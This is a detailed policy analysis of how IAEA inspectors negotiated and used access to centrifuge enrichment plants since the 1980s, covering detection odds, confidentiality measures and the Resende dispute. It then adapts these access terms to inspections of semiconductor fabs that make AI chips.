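When the first centrifuge plants came under safeguards (the IAEA's system of checks), the agency had never safeguarded an enrichment plant and had no definitive procedures for one, according to an IAEA article from the period. The agency needed the owners' cooperation to develop such procedures.

In an interview in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a former IAEA official recalls that inspectors asked to enter Urenco's plant at Almelo, in the Netherlands, and the operator refused. He says the operator accepted inspectors working outside the hall, but this gave them no assurance that the plant was not enriching uranium further or diverting it. He dates his part in the negotiations to 1985, two years after they ended, so he may be remembering the work of putting the agreement into practice.

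*The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) reconstructs the dispute over centrifuge plant inspections from released British, American and German government papers. Disagreements among states and inspectorates, especially over access to sensitive areas, had held up a standard approach for more than a decade. The Hexapartite Safeguards Project (HSP) began in November 1980 to settle them. It brought together the six countries that held or were developing centrifuge technology (the United States, Japan, Australia, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands), along with the IAEA and Euratom, the European inspectorate.

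The United States wanted both to protect its own centrifuge programme and to have effective inspections abroad. *Views on International Safeguards at Uranium Enrichment Plant*, by Menzel, Boright and Brenner, set out the American position before the talks, including the need to avoid exposing sensitive information. West Germany and Japan disagreed with the United States about whether safeguards should include any search for undeclared material and activities.

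Walker finds some of the sharpest disagreements within Urenco. During the first year, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands tried to agree on a common position and sometimes failed completely. By late 1981, the British and West Germans feared that the Dutch would settle terms for Almelo with the inspectors on their own. Those terms would go into a facility attachment, the document that applies a safeguards agreement to a particular plant. Walker concedes that the partnership arguably slowed the search for an approach at Almelo. He still thinks that keeping the three countries together, with the limited access they eventually accepted, did more to limit the spread of nuclear weapons than a separate Dutch deal would have done.

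The talks ended in early 1983, on 4 February according to *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades* or in March according to Boyer, Gordon and Jo. The participants chose limited-frequency unannounced access (LFUA), under which inspectors can enter the cascade hall at short notice but only a limited number of times a year. The project's report, which Menzel published in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, calls LFUA the best solution for commercial centrifuge plants in countries that have joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

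LFUA was a compromise between keeping inspectors out of the hall and letting them roam it every week. Inspectors who stayed outside could not rule out the production of highly enriched uranium. Weekly access would give them the best chance of catching it, but would also expose owners the most. Because LFUA visits were unannounced, inspectors could learn more from each one and accept fewer of them. The participants also concluded that the rules should be clear and apply equally to every technology holder, so that no owner would have to expose more than its competitors did.

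### How American engineers reduced 290 options to ten

Team 4, one of the project's working groups, studied access to cascade areas. The American contribution was the 1981 study by Gordon and colleagues at three national laboratories and Union Carbide, which ran a government enrichment plant. They applied their method to a centrifuge plant planned at Portsmouth, Ohio, with eight process buildings, each containing eight groups of six cascades.

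Gordon and colleagues began by listing fixed and portable radiation detectors that might work in the buildings. They then combined each detector with a purpose, a place and a division of labour between inspectors and plant staff. The two purposes were to confirm that the plant held no highly enriched uranium and to check the declared quantities of uranium. For fixed detectors, inspectors could do all the work, install the detectors and leave maintenance to staff, or leave both to staff and check the equipment remotely. Either inspectors or staff could carry the portable detectors.

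The number of combinations follows from these choices:

Fixed: 5 detectors × 3 divisions of labour × 5 places × 2 purposes = 150

Portable: 7 detectors × 2 divisions of labour × 5 places × 2 purposes = 140

Total: 290

They rejected 171 combinations as irrelevant, often for physical reasons. For example, a detector designed to clip onto a cascade pipe is no use on the roof, which has none. They judged another 26 impracticable and 9 ineffective. That left 84, of which 77 could serve as a main method and 7 only as a supplement.

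Next they grouped combinations that required similar access. They merged two of the five places, the cascade floor and the neighbouring utility bays, because they saw little reason to let inspectors into the utility bays but not the cascade floor. That left four places where inspectors could do all the work, with either fixed or portable detectors, making eight strategies. There were also three arrangements in which staff took over some of the work. These applied only to the two places inside the building, because inspectors could work outside without seeing anything secret. They added six strategies, for a total of 14.

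Merging similar strategies reduced the 14 to eight. Gordon and colleagues then reached the final ten by adding two that combined fixed and portable detectors, because a mixture might work much better than either alone.

The method led the engineers to consider arrangements that neither side might have proposed, and to record why they rejected each one they dropped. The judgments were less secure, because a small group of Union Carbide employees made them after talking to experts at the laboratories, sometimes with very little experimental evidence. Gordon and colleagues warned that some of the ten might prove impracticable, and did not calculate how likely each was to detect a violation.

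### Which places exposed the most

Gordon and colleagues gave the five places no scores, but their descriptions imply an order.

The cascade floor exposed the most technology and offered the most useful information. Centrifuges and their pipes, valves, cables and instruments filled almost all of the floor. The engineers didn't divide it into more and less sensitive parts, because they thought an inspector in any corridor would see about the same amount.

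The utility bays, at the ends of the building, held pumps, electrical equipment and chemical traps for uranium hexafluoride. Entry could still reveal important technology, and the operator would have to build a long, high wall to hide the cascades. A smaller wall would be enough if inspectors only needed to reach the traps.

The crane bays were above the machines. Inspectors could climb covered stairs or ladders to an overhead crane and have special equipment place a detector on a centrifuge below. They would learn less about the technology there than on the floor. One or two cameras could watch each crane bay, which also made the bays suitable for detectors installed by staff.

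Ports in the end walls would let inspectors install and service instruments from outside. The plant's design included none, and each building would have needed 8 to 48.

The roof was the least intrusive place to take measurements. Penetrating gamma rays from a decay product of uranium-238 might reveal an unexpected store of uranium below. But inspectors would have needed a fixed array of detectors to look for highly enriched uranium, because a portable area monitor would have picked up too little radiation at that height.

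Six of the ten strategies depended on this plant's cranes, roof or walls. That may help explain why the HSP's common rule relied on inspectors entering the hall, which they can do at a plant of any design.

### How often inspectors would have to enter

The choice of instrument affected exposure as much as the choice of place. The table groups the ten strategies into five pairs.

| Arrangement | Where | Estimated entry |
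|---|---|---|
| Inspectors use portable detectors | Cascade and utility areas, or overhead crane | Weekly to monthly |
| Inspectors install fixed detectors | Cascade and utility areas, or crane bays | Quarterly to annually |
| Inspectors use both | Cascade and utility areas, or crane bays | Quarterly |
| Staff install or use detectors, with remote checks | Cascade and utility areas, or crane bays | Little or none |
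| Inspectors work from outside | Roof or wall ports | Little or none |

Inspectors using portable detectors would enter the plant 12 to 52 times a year, because they would learn about it only while they were there. Fixed detectors would keep measuring between inspections and could cut the number of visits to between one and four a year. Inspectors would return mainly to maintain the detectors and check them for tampering, so reliable equipment and good remote checks would mean fewer visits.

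The arrangements in the last two rows look best for the owner but relied on the least proven technology. If staff installed the equipment themselves, inspectors would have to confirm remotely that it was in the right place and working properly. Gordon and colleagues knew of nobody who had tried this. Inspectors might also need to enter occasionally to check that the arrangement's assumptions still held.

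### Why staff could not carry the camera

Sending a plant employee in with a camera seemed to be a way to avoid letting inspectors enter. Gordon and colleagues considered having the inspector choose the order in which the employee recorded different places. The inspector could then use a clock in the recorder to check whether the time between places matched the distance. In another version, the camera would travel on a cart that measured its own movement and detected electronic markers along the way.

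They judged both versions unworkable because the plant's staff would control the camera, the recorder and the measuring equipment. Staff could film the wrong place or present one piece of equipment as another. A film also does not prove which centrifuge it shows, especially in a hall full of similar machines. They did accept cameras in fixed positions, because inspectors could check where each one was and what it could see.

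The engineers were less strict about some radiation detectors. To search for unexpected stores of uranium, inspectors needed to know the detector's position only to within a few metres. Staff could carry a sealed detector that exchanged encrypted signals with devices at known locations to prove roughly where it had been. Checking a particular pipe or centrifuge required much greater precision, and the engineers found no feasible way to verify the detector's position that precisely from a distance.

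### The agreed terms

Under the terms that Boyer, Gordon and Jo describe, an operator must let inspectors into the cascade hall within two hours of a request. Inspectors can make the request during an announced routine visit or arrive without notice. For plants of up to about 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year, the HSP expected an average of 4 to 12 visits a year inside the cascade areas and 12 to 15 outside them. One trip can count towards both totals.

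The range of 4 to 12 visits a year overlaps with the American estimates. Gordon and colleagues suggested at most 4 visits a year for fixed detectors and at least 12 for portable ones. The HSP therefore accepted fewer visits than they had thought an inspector with portable detectors would usually need.

Two hours gives staff time to cover equipment, put away documents and find escorts, but is probably too short for an operator to reconnect a cascade that has been making highly enriched uranium and remove all the evidence. The right delay depends on what an operator could hide before inspectors enter. Gordon and colleagues listed this delay among the factors that determine how often inspectors need to come.

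A simple formula, which Boyer, Gordon and Jo use for a different kind of cheating, shows how much the number of visits matters:

P = 1 − (1 − T / T₀)^r

P is the chance that at least one visit coincides with the violation, T is the number of days the violation lasts, T₀ is the period in which it could happen, and r is the number of random visits. An operator who converts a twentieth of a 1,000-tonne plant needs about 37 days to make a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium from natural uranium, or about 8 days from uranium enriched to 5 percent.

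| Days of illicit production | 4 visits a year | 12 visits a year |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 35 percent | 72 percent |
| 8 | 8 percent | 23 percent |

These figures assume that the operator can convert the cascade instantly and leave no trace, so the real chances of detection should be higher. Altered pipes could remain visible before and after production, and uranium deposits could stay in the equipment. Even so, the lower figures fall far short of the IAEA's goal of detecting a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month with "high confidence". With only four visits a year, the approach relies heavily on lasting evidence and on operators being unwilling to risk getting caught.

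### What inspectors could measure and record

The HSP recommended that inspectors inside the hall make what *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades* describes as a "go/no-go" measurement, checking whether the product gas contains less than 20 percent uranium-235. A detector outside a pipe can pick up the low-energy gamma rays that uranium-235 gives off. A higher reading can mean more enriched gas, but it can also mean more gas in the pipe or uranium stuck to its walls, so the inspector has to separate these effects.

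The test lets inspectors answer the most important question without an exact measurement. A rival who saw a result of "below 20 percent" would not learn whether the product is enriched to 3 or 5 percent, how quickly the gas is flowing or how well each machine performs. The written record can be equally brief. But the inspector will see some equipment on the way to the pipe, so the operator has to protect what is visible along the route as well as the data.

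Gordon and colleagues had assumed that inspectors would look around whenever they entered the cascade area. Comparing the pipes with the declared design could reveal a new connection that a measurement at one point would miss. This comparison becomes less useful as the operator covers more equipment or keeps more of it away from the inspectors' route. The two sides could settle such details for each plant in its facility attachment.

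Inspectors had more freedom outside the hall. They examined records, weighed and measured cylinders, and used seals and cameras to track material between visits. The HSP also required that they have a chance to check feed before it entered the process, and product and tails before they left the plant.

They do not have to check every cylinder. The 2010 paper by Boyer and colleagues models a 1,000-tonne plant that fills 118 product cylinders a year, each with about 60 kilograms of uranium-235. An operator would have to take material from at least two cylinders to divert 75 kilograms. The IAEA's approximate formula for a 50 percent chance of checking at least one of them gives

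118 × (1 − 0.5^(1/2)) ≈ 35 cylinders

That is about three a month. Weighing a cylinder shows whether any material is missing, a gamma measurement shows whether the enrichment is roughly right, and laboratory analysis of a sample can detect smaller differences. Inspectors learn little about how a centrifuge works from the cylinders, so this part of the inspection was easier for owners to accept.

### What each side gained and gave up

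Owners gained a predictable limit on exposure. They could plan for 4 to 12 entries a year and had two hours to prepare for each. The test for highly enriched uranium did not require them to hand over detailed operating data. They gave up the Almelo operator's position that inspectors should not enter the hall at all.

Inspectors gained the right to make surprise visits but accepted that they could not be in the hall all the time. An operator that had just been visited might expect some time before the next visit, unless the inspectors scheduled visits at random. Inspectors also depended on the operator to open the doors within two hours.

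The checks outside the hall were limited by measurement error, which grows with the amount of uranium passing through the plant and which no extra right of entry could remove. Using an error of 0.2 percent, Boyer and colleagues calculate an uncertainty of 26 kilograms of uranium-235 a year for their 1,000-tonne plant. The IAEA raises an alarm at three times the uncertainty, or 78 kilograms, slightly more than one significant quantity. At a 3,000-tonne plant the alarm level would be 228 kilograms, so an operator could remove several significant quantities and face less than an even chance of being detected by this calculation. The HSP's expected visit numbers applied only up to about 1,000 tonnes, close to the size at which the alarm level passes one significant quantity.

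The largest gap was undeclared feed. *Defining the Needs for Non Destructive Assay* (Boyer, Swinhoe and colleagues, 2009) describes how an operator could exploit it by secretly attaching a cylinder that inspectors have never seen, enriching the uranium to a normal level and removing the product without recording it. The declared quantities would still balance because neither the feed nor the product appears in the accounts. An inspector testing the gas in the cascade would find low-enriched uranium, as declared.

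Boyer, Gordon and Jo give the example of an operator that uses a fifth of a 1,000-tonne plant for undeclared production. It could make low-enriched uranium containing 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in just 19 days. A small secret plant could then enrich this to weapons grade with only about a quarter of the separative work needed to start from natural uranium.

The HSP did not address undeclared feed. One reason may be that the countries disagreed over whether safeguards should look for undeclared material, and they could agree on visits to the hall without settling that question. Better access to the hall alone would not have closed this gap, because the evidence was at the feed and withdrawal stations outside. Boyer, Gordon and Jo report that in 2006 inspectors were still visiting centrifuge plants up to 21 times a year but could not detect undeclared production of low-enriched uranium.

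## How access to enrichment plants has worked since 1983

The rule for entering cascade halls has changed little since 1983. Under the 1983 agreement, inspectors were expected to make 4 to 12 visits a year. *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) gives the usual range as 4 to 14. But the plants have grown, and inspectors have added methods that the 1983 talks did not cover.

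### What happens on a visit

Plant staff accompany inspectors along an assigned path through the hall, according to Curtis (2015), in *Radiation-Triggered Surveillance for UF6 Monitoring*. The inspectors look for cylinders attached inside the hall and for cascades connected in series to reach higher enrichment. To spot changes, they compare the pipes with albums of reference photographs. Durst and colleagues write that the albums contain sensitive design information, so they normally stay at the plant in a secure enclosure. The national regulator and the IAEA seal the enclosure jointly, so neither can open it without the other finding out.

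A centrifuge's casing hides its rotors, bearings and other internal parts, and the IAEA does not need to verify them. Instrument displays are harder to protect because they can show how the operator runs the process. *Implementing Safeguards-by-Design at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Laughter, McCowan and colleagues, 2012) recommends displays that staff can switch off from a central point, temporary curtains or covers, and a fixed route from which inspectors can still see the pipes they need to check.

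Inspectors have some rights that they can rarely use. The IAEA's criteria include taking gas samples inside the cascade hall, but Durst and colleagues report that this seldom happens. In some countries, inspectors also cannot make unannounced entries at night, at weekends or on holidays, so an operator would know on a Friday evening that no inspector could arrive unannounced for more than 60 hours.

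The largest visit is the annual check of the plant's whole stock of uranium. Depending on the plant's size, it can take 10 inspectors five working days.

### Why larger plants strained the rules

According to Curtis, the HSP's participants concluded that at plants with a capacity below 2,000 tonnes of separative work a year, checks outside the cascade hall and visits inside it would be enough to deter an operator from using undeclared feed. They also debated monitoring the whole boundary of the cascade area with cameras and seals, but decided the visits made this unnecessary. Some newer plants have capacities far above 2,000 tonnes a year.

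Inspectors' work outside the cascade hall grows almost in proportion to the size of the plant. Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues calculated how many measurements inspectors would need for a 50 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a significant quantity of declared uranium in *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Inspection Frequency and Remote Monitoring Issues* (2010).

| Plant capacity, tonnes of separative work a year | Cylinders a year | Measurements a year | Of which laboratory samples |
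|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 274 | 72 | 20 |
| 3,000 | 1,644 | 429 | 119 |
| 9,000 | 4,932 | 1,281 | 356 |

If the IAEA is confident that a country has no secret nuclear activities, it can accept a lower chance of detection. At a 20 percent chance of detection, the largest plant would need 457 measurements instead of 1,281.

Time is a more serious problem inside the hall. The same study concludes that unannounced visits can detect highly enriched uranium only if the operator needs about 20 to 30 days to make a significant quantity, which is likely only at small plants. Goldston, Walker and Glaser (2016), in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, calculated that even a 500-tonne plant with a month's stock of 5 percent uranium could make 1.7 significant quantities in three days, once the operator had reconnected the cascades. With 14 random visits a year, the chance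 that one would fall within those three days is

1 − (1 − 3/365)^14 ≈ 11 percent

Like the earlier estimates for 4 and 12 visits, this one is probably too low because it ignores the time and traces of reconnection.

### What a swipe can reveal

In the 1990s the IAEA began using environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces and a laboratory analyses the dust. Uranium hexafluoride that escapes from a pipe reacts with moisture in the air to form small solid particles, which settle on nearby surfaces. The laboratory can measure the share of uranium-235 in these particles. If a plant's operator has declared that it enriches uranium to no more than 5 percent, the operator has to explain a particle enriched to 60 percent.

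Inspectors collect swipe samples with standard kits, bag them and take them off site. Laughter and colleagues describe extensive sampling at the outset to record what is normal for the plant, then random sampling. The national authority can receive a duplicate of each sample to check the IAEA's result.

A swipe can show that highly enriched uranium was present, but not how much the plant made. It may not show when the uranium was enriched, because dust can be old or arrive on equipment from another site. Neither a swipe nor a test of the gas can detect undeclared feed that the operator enriches only to the normal level.

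A swipe sample also might not give early warning. Goldston and colleagues point out that when an operator first opens pipes to reconnect cascades, the escaping uranium is still at its ordinary enrichment. They suggest looking for hydrogen fluoride, a gas that forms when the escaping uranium hexafluoride reacts with moisture in the air and that is easier to detect quickly.

Dust could also reveal information that inspectors do not need. The range of enrichment in the particles might show how the operator runs the plant, including how much uranium-235 it leaves in the tails. Uranium-236 could show that the plant had processed uranium recovered from used fuel. Traces of metal or carbon fibre might give clues about the machines. These are possibilities inferred from how the method works, not known leaks.

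The state can limit what inspectors learn by agreeing with the IAEA where they may take swipes. According to Durst and colleagues, an operator that cannot allow sampling at a requested place must make every reasonable effort to offer an alternative. The state can analyse its duplicate swipe to find out what the sample contains, but only after the inspectors have left with theirs. A stricter agreement could limit the laboratory to analysing the uranium.

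### Managed access and confidentiality

The Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its existing safeguards agreement, lets inspectors visit more places and look for undeclared nuclear material and activities. Article 7 provides for managed access. Britain's version, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2024), requires the IAEA to agree to managed access if the state requests it for safety or physical security, to stop the spread of information useful for making nuclear weapons, or "to protect proprietary or commercially sensitive information".

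The same article limits this right. The arrangements "shall not preclude the Agency from conducting activities necessary" to resolve a question or inconsistency about what the state has declared. An operator can therefore cover a machine or propose a different route, but inspectors must still be able to resolve the question.

Britain, which has nuclear weapons, has a protocol with narrower wording than the standard one. Durst and colleagues write that managed access under the standard protocol must not prevent inspectors from obtaining "credible assurance" that there is no undeclared material or activity. Obtaining that assurance is a broader task than resolving a particular question.

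Under the British text, the state may identify in advance the places where managed access might apply. Durst and colleagues tell plant designers that the operator and national authority must do so. Identifying these places in advance helps inspectors because the operator cannot then make a false claim of secrecy on the day of the visit.

Other articles of the British protocol limit the burden of these visits:

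- The IAEA gives at least 24 hours' written notice, with its reasons. If inspectors are already at the site for another inspection, two hours can be enough, or less in exceptional cases.
- Visits take place during working hours unless the state agrees otherwise.
- Officials may accompany inspectors but must not delay them.
- The state has three months to reject an inspector whom the IAEA proposes.

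Durst and colleagues warn that if an operator hides too much, inspectors may be unable to reach a conclusion, and the matter could go to the IAEA's Board of Governors. Before that happens, the two sides normally clarify the arrangements and the inspectors try again.

The IAEA must also protect what it learns. The preamble to Britain's protocol restates the agency's duty to "take every precaution to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets". The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Radioactive Waste Management Programmes* (2025) confirms that its standard safeguards agreements include measures to protect sensitive technology and proprietary or classified information. This duty covers what inspectors remember as well as what they write down, but the IAEA can control documents much more easily than memories. Keeping the photographs at the plant leaves it fewer documents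 to control.

### The dispute at Resende

In April 2004 Brazil barred IAEA inspectors from viewing much of its centrifuge plant at Resende, in the state of Rio de Janeiro. IAEA officials said that walls and coverings hid some of the equipment, according to NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear threats. Brazil admitted covering part of it and said it was protecting its own technology. It claimed that the centrifuges had taken 20 years of research and cost $1 billion (MercoPress, *IAEA and Brazil agree on atomic inspection*, 2004).

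The IAEA wanted to see more of the centrifuges to be sure that nobody was diverting uranium. In October the IAEA and Brazil agreed to try a restricted visit. According to Dawn's *UN experts inspect Brazilian N-plant* (2004), three experts spent a day at the plant to check whether the restrictions would impede their work. They could see sample points, connections and pipes, the plant operator's press office told Brazzil, a news site about Brazil. The rest of the centrifuge equipment was off limits.

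On 25 November the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, announced an agreement in principle. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005) reports that the IAEA had accepted Brazil's proposal. It quotes ElBaradei as saying the proposal would allow "credible inspections" while protecting commercial secrets. The plant opened its first cascade in 2006, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *INB completes first stage of uranium enrichment plant*.

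Inspectors with access to the pipes and connections could look for undeclared piping and check whether the gas was highly enriched. They could also measure the uranium entering and leaving the plant. But they could not examine the centrifuges to estimate the plant's capacity, so it would have been harder to tell whether the plant was making more than it declared.

Iran Watch's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* is more critical. It argues that if the machines are shielded, inspectors can only compare what goes in with what comes out, and that the unexplained difference could be considerable at a plant as large as Resende. This criticism seems overstated for the final arrangement, because inspectors could also see the pipes.

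The article also suggests that Brazil was more likely hiding where its centrifuge design came from than protecting a trade secret. In 1996 Brazil had arrested Karl-Heinz Schaab, a former employee of a German company that developed centrifuges for Urenco. Germany wanted to prosecute him for selling blueprints. His arrest does not prove that Brazil used a foreign design, but it shows why inspectors may find a claim of secrecy hard to judge. They cannot confirm that a covered machine contains a trade secret without seeing it, but they can more easily judge whether the cover stops them from checking what they came to check.

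The compromise later included equipment that many other operators refuse. Curtis describes Resende as an exception because it allows limited camera use inside the cascade halls and electronic seals on disconnected cylinders. The coverings may have made the cameras easier to accept, since a picture of a covered centrifuge reveals little about it.

The Brazilian-Argentine agency ABACC also inspects nuclear sites in the two countries, under an agreement with both governments and the IAEA. In *Non-Proliferation and Safeguards*, Peixoto (2010) says one of ABACC's main achievements is applying this agreement while protecting sensitive technological and commercial information. This is ABACC's own claim, so it is weak evidence that no secrets leaked.

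### Fewer visits or shorter holds

At most plants, the disagreement was more about how often inspectors came and how long products had to wait for them than about covering machines. Boyer, Gordon and Jo proposed in 2006 to manage this trade-off with a "mailbox", a secure computer where the operator files daily declarations and cannot change them later.

Each day the operator would enter in the mailbox the final weight and uranium content of the cylinders it had received or filled. It would hold each cylinder for an agreed number of days before using or shipping it. Inspectors would arrive at random times, open the mailbox and check some of the cylinders still on site. The operator would file its figures without knowing whether anyone would check them.

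Fuel factories had already used mailboxes for about two decades. Boyer, Gordon and Jo wanted enrichment plants to also declare, almost immediately, which cylinders were connected to the process. The IAEA would be able to switch on cameras at the connection points when it announced an inspection, so the operator could not secretly remove an undeclared cylinder before the inspectors reached it.

They compared four schedules for a 1,000-tonne plant. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their figures, and the last column also relies on the assumption that the plant fills 118 product cylinders a year.

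| Inspections a year | Days each cylinder must wait | Days per inspection | Inspection days a year | Product cylinders waiting at any time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 32 | 5 | 30 | 10.3 |
| 10 | 20 | 3 | 30 | 6.5 |
| 14 | 14 | 3 | 42 | 4.5 |
| 18 | 11 | 2 | 36 | 3.6 |

In every row, the number of inspections multiplied by the waiting time is about 200 days, because the chance that a cylinder is still at the plant when inspectors arrive depends on both. An operator that wanted to halve its waiting time would have to accept about twice as many inspections.

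Boyer, Gordon and Jo thought 10 to 14 inspections a year would suit both plant operators and the IAEA. With fewer, operators would probably not tolerate the wait between inspections, and with more, the IAEA would have to make more trips than it wanted. The risk of undeclared feed is a reason to choose the upper end of this range, since the IAEA would need 13 random inspections a year for a 50 percent chance of catching the 19-day scheme in their earlier example.

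The existing system had a nominal 30-day wait. The IAEA had sometimes made extra visits at operators' request so that they could ship uranium to a fuel factory on time. A 14-day wait might make these visits unnecessary. Waiting does not stop the centrifuges, so the operator loses no enrichment, but it needs storage space and may deliver late.

The IAEA adopted much of this approach. Curtis wrote that by 2015 it was using mailbox declarations and short-notice inspections, but he thought the inspections were too infrequent to replace continuous monitoring. Durst and colleagues had put the number of short-notice random inspections at 3 to 6 a year. Even six would give only a 28 percent chance of catching the 19-day scheme.

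### Cameras and continuous monitors

Operators and national authorities generally do not allow cameras in cascade halls. Cameras are more common at the feed and withdrawal stations outside the halls, especially during the annual inventory. In March 2015 the IAEA said it was using cameras and seals in the feed and withdrawal area of Iran's Natanz plant.

Operators may object even there, because a camera in a busy area records everything staff do nearby. Curtis expects that sending images off site would be especially difficult to arrange and that inspectors would probably have to review them at the plant. Seals on the cylinder stations would reveal less but disrupt work more, because staff who needed to break one would have to wait if no inspector was present.

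Cameras also add to inspectors' work. Most start recording when something moves, and in a busy area they can produce thousands of files a month. Curtis proposes triggering them with the radiation from a passing cylinder, so people walking by would not set them off. His design still includes cameras that photograph the whole area at regular intervals, so it would reduce the inspectors' work more than the risk of exposing the operator's trade secrets.

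Monitors attached to pipes reveal less than cameras. One type, the continuous enrichment monitor, sends a periodic message to the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna. A newer type combines radiation, temperature and pressure readings to calculate the enrichment of the gas, and Goldston and colleagues reported in 2016 that the IAEA was beginning to use it. Their 4,000-tonne example plant would need 24 of these monitors, because each of its eight units needs one on the feed pipe, one on the product pipe and one on the tails pipe.

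If the plant also shared readings from the scales under its cylinders, and an automatic station checked each cylinder before it left, the operator might be able to ship uranium without waiting for inspectors. That would be a large benefit, but the data would reveal the plant's output almost in real time. The IAEA also could not fully control the scales, because the operator owns them.

An operator could defeat all these monitors by claiming to have shut down part of the plant for maintenance. The monitors would then show no flow, and inspectors might have to enter the hall to confirm that nobody was reconnecting the cascades. False alarms would also cause unnecessary visits, so Goldston and colleagues want them to be extremely rare.

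To limit the information that leaves the plant, Boyer and colleagues considered sending Vienna only a coloured status signal each day, with detailed inspection data following less often. Green would mean that everything was normal, while yellow, orange and red would show increasingly serious losses of data. But a green signal would not give inspectors the data to check that the monitors had worked properly. A failure would also have greater consequences at a larger plant. If data went out weekly, one complete failure at a 9,000-tonne plant could leave 96 cylinders unchecked.

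### Practice in 2025

Recent sources give more detail on training and inspection totals than on what happens inside cascade halls. ABACC reports 119 inspections at 75 facilities in Brazil and Argentina in 2025, with 45 surveillance cameras installed. These totals include other kinds of nuclear sites, so they do not show how often inspectors entered an enrichment plant.

In December 2025, ABACC trained six of its own inspectors and six from the IAEA in procedures for Brazilian enrichment plants. Part of the course took place at Resende, the plant at the centre of the 2004 dispute.

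Urenco has converted a retired centrifuge plant at Capenhurst, in England, into a centre where the IAEA can train inspectors and test equipment. World Nuclear News' *IAEA Centre of Excellence launched at Capenhurst* reported that the centre would be fully operational in 2025. Inspectors can practise there without interrupting production.

### Evidence of lost production and leaked secrets

The available guidance suggests that most inspections do not stop an enrichment plant, and Laughter and colleagues expect operations to continue while inspectors work. The annual inventory can be more disruptive, although Durst and colleagues describe a version that does not require the operator to shut down and empty the plant. If the plant cannot weigh cylinders while they are connected, staff have to replace the partly filled ones with cylinders that inspectors have already checked.

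Boyer, Gordon and Jo do not give a figure for production lost to inspections or describe an inspector leaking a secret, and neither does Curtis. Their papers are about catching violations, so they would not necessarily mention lost production or leaks. An operator might also keep a leak quiet to avoid drawing attention to the secret, and the IAEA might do so to protect its reputation. A lack of published cases therefore would not show whether the chance of a serious leak at a fab was closer to 0.01 percent or 1 percent per visit.

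## Writing access terms for a fab

An operator that cannot calculate the risk of a leak can still limit what inspectors see. In the nuclear system, these limits go into each plant's facility attachment. According to Durst and colleagues, the IAEA usually writes the first draft from models for similar plants, then negotiates it with the operator and the national authority. The attachment can specify which instruments inspectors use, how often they use them, and what data and samples they collect. No such models exist for fabs, so the terms suggested here combine nuclear practice with inferences about how fabs work.

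### Six decisions, in order

The order of the decisions matters because each one limits the next. If the two sides started with what the operator may cover, they could not tell which covers would interfere with the inspection.

The access terms should first state the question the inspection has to answer, preferably one with a yes-or-no answer, like the centrifuge inspectors' test for highly enriched uranium. In a scanner bay, the question could be whether the building contains the 80 declared scanners and no others. A vague question, such as whether the fab is complying with the agreement, would give inspectors a reason to look at almost anything. IAEA guidance for designers of enrichment plants describes a list of "essential equipment" that the agency draws up for each plant. The agency considers the plant capable of operating until that equipment is gone or disabled. If a similar list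 for a fab contained only scanners, inspectors would have no routine reason to examine an etching tool.

Access terms need to address anomalies separately. Gordon and colleagues left anomalies out of their study of cascade access because they thought these needed separate treatment. A broken seal, for instance, might justify opening a scanner that inspectors could not open on a routine visit.

The drafters would next choose the least revealing place and instrument that would let inspectors answer the question. They could consider, in order, the gate, the floor below the cleanroom, a window, the aisle beside the scanners and the inside of a machine. They would stop at the first place that is good enough, which for reading serial numbers is the aisle.

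The notice period should be shorter than the time an operator needs to hide a violation. Baker notes that the Additional Protocol cut the notice for inspections already authorised under older agreements from 24 hours to two. Even 24 hours would probably be short enough for a scanner count, but no practical notice period would be short enough for a wafer count unless someone was already watching the exits. Scher and colleagues suggest in their draft treaty that inspectors should be able to reach any large group of AI chips within 12 hours of an airport with international flights, and a fab agreement could include a similar rule.

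The operator can then decide what to cover or switch off along the route. A simple rule would let it cover anything too small to hide what the inspectors are looking for. During a scanner count, staff could cover a screen, a nameplate or a pump without explanation, but not anything large enough to hide a scanner, which is about the size of a bus. During a search for undeclared wafers, they could cover only things smaller than a wafer carrier.

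The fifth decision is what inspectors may record. For a count, they need only each scanner's serial number, position and seal number. For AI training sites, Scher and colleagues would bar inspectors from removing data or storage devices and would log inspectors' access to data. A fab could use the same rules and keep any photographs in a cabinet sealed by both sides, as enrichment plants do. The agreement should also limit what the inspecting agency passes on to governments. A government may need to know that inspectors found all 80 scanners, but not where each one stands.

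Finally, the drafters need a fallback for when an operator refuses entry. Asking for an explanation is not enough, since Baker reports that Syria and Iran did not answer some of the IAEA's requests for information. The production halt that Scher and colleagues propose for unmonitored plants would be out of proportion to a short delay, because a fab shipping 50,000 wafers a month at $20,000 each produces about $33 million of wafers a day. A cheaper first step would be to stop shipments but let production continue, which would keep the wafers available for inspection. Production would halt only if the refusal lasted for an agreed number of days.

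The table applies these decisions to two questions about the example fab.

| Decision | Counting scanners | Checking output |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Are the 80 declared scanners, and no others, in the building? | Did the fab ship more wafers this quarter than it declared? |
| Place and instrument | Scanner aisles; eyesight and numbered seals | Docking ports and exits; sealed carrier counters |
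| Notice and route | Two hours; past all 80 scanners and into three large rooms chosen that day | Counters run all the time; two hours' notice for a direct route to service them |
| Covers | Anything smaller than a scanner, except serial numbers and seals | Anything that does not block a counter or hide a carrier |
| Record | Serial number, position and seal number | One daily total for each group of counters |
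| If the operator refuses entry | Watch for large crates at the exits and return within 24 hours | Hold shipments until inspectors have checked the counters |

### Testing the centrifuge measures in a scanner bay

Most of the measures that protect centrifuges would also work for counting scanners. Checking output is harder.

| Centrifuge measure | Counting scanners | Checking output |
|---|---|---|
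| Two-hour deadline for entry | Works | Fails unless someone or something watches the exits |
| Fixed route | Works with random detours | Works for servicing counters |
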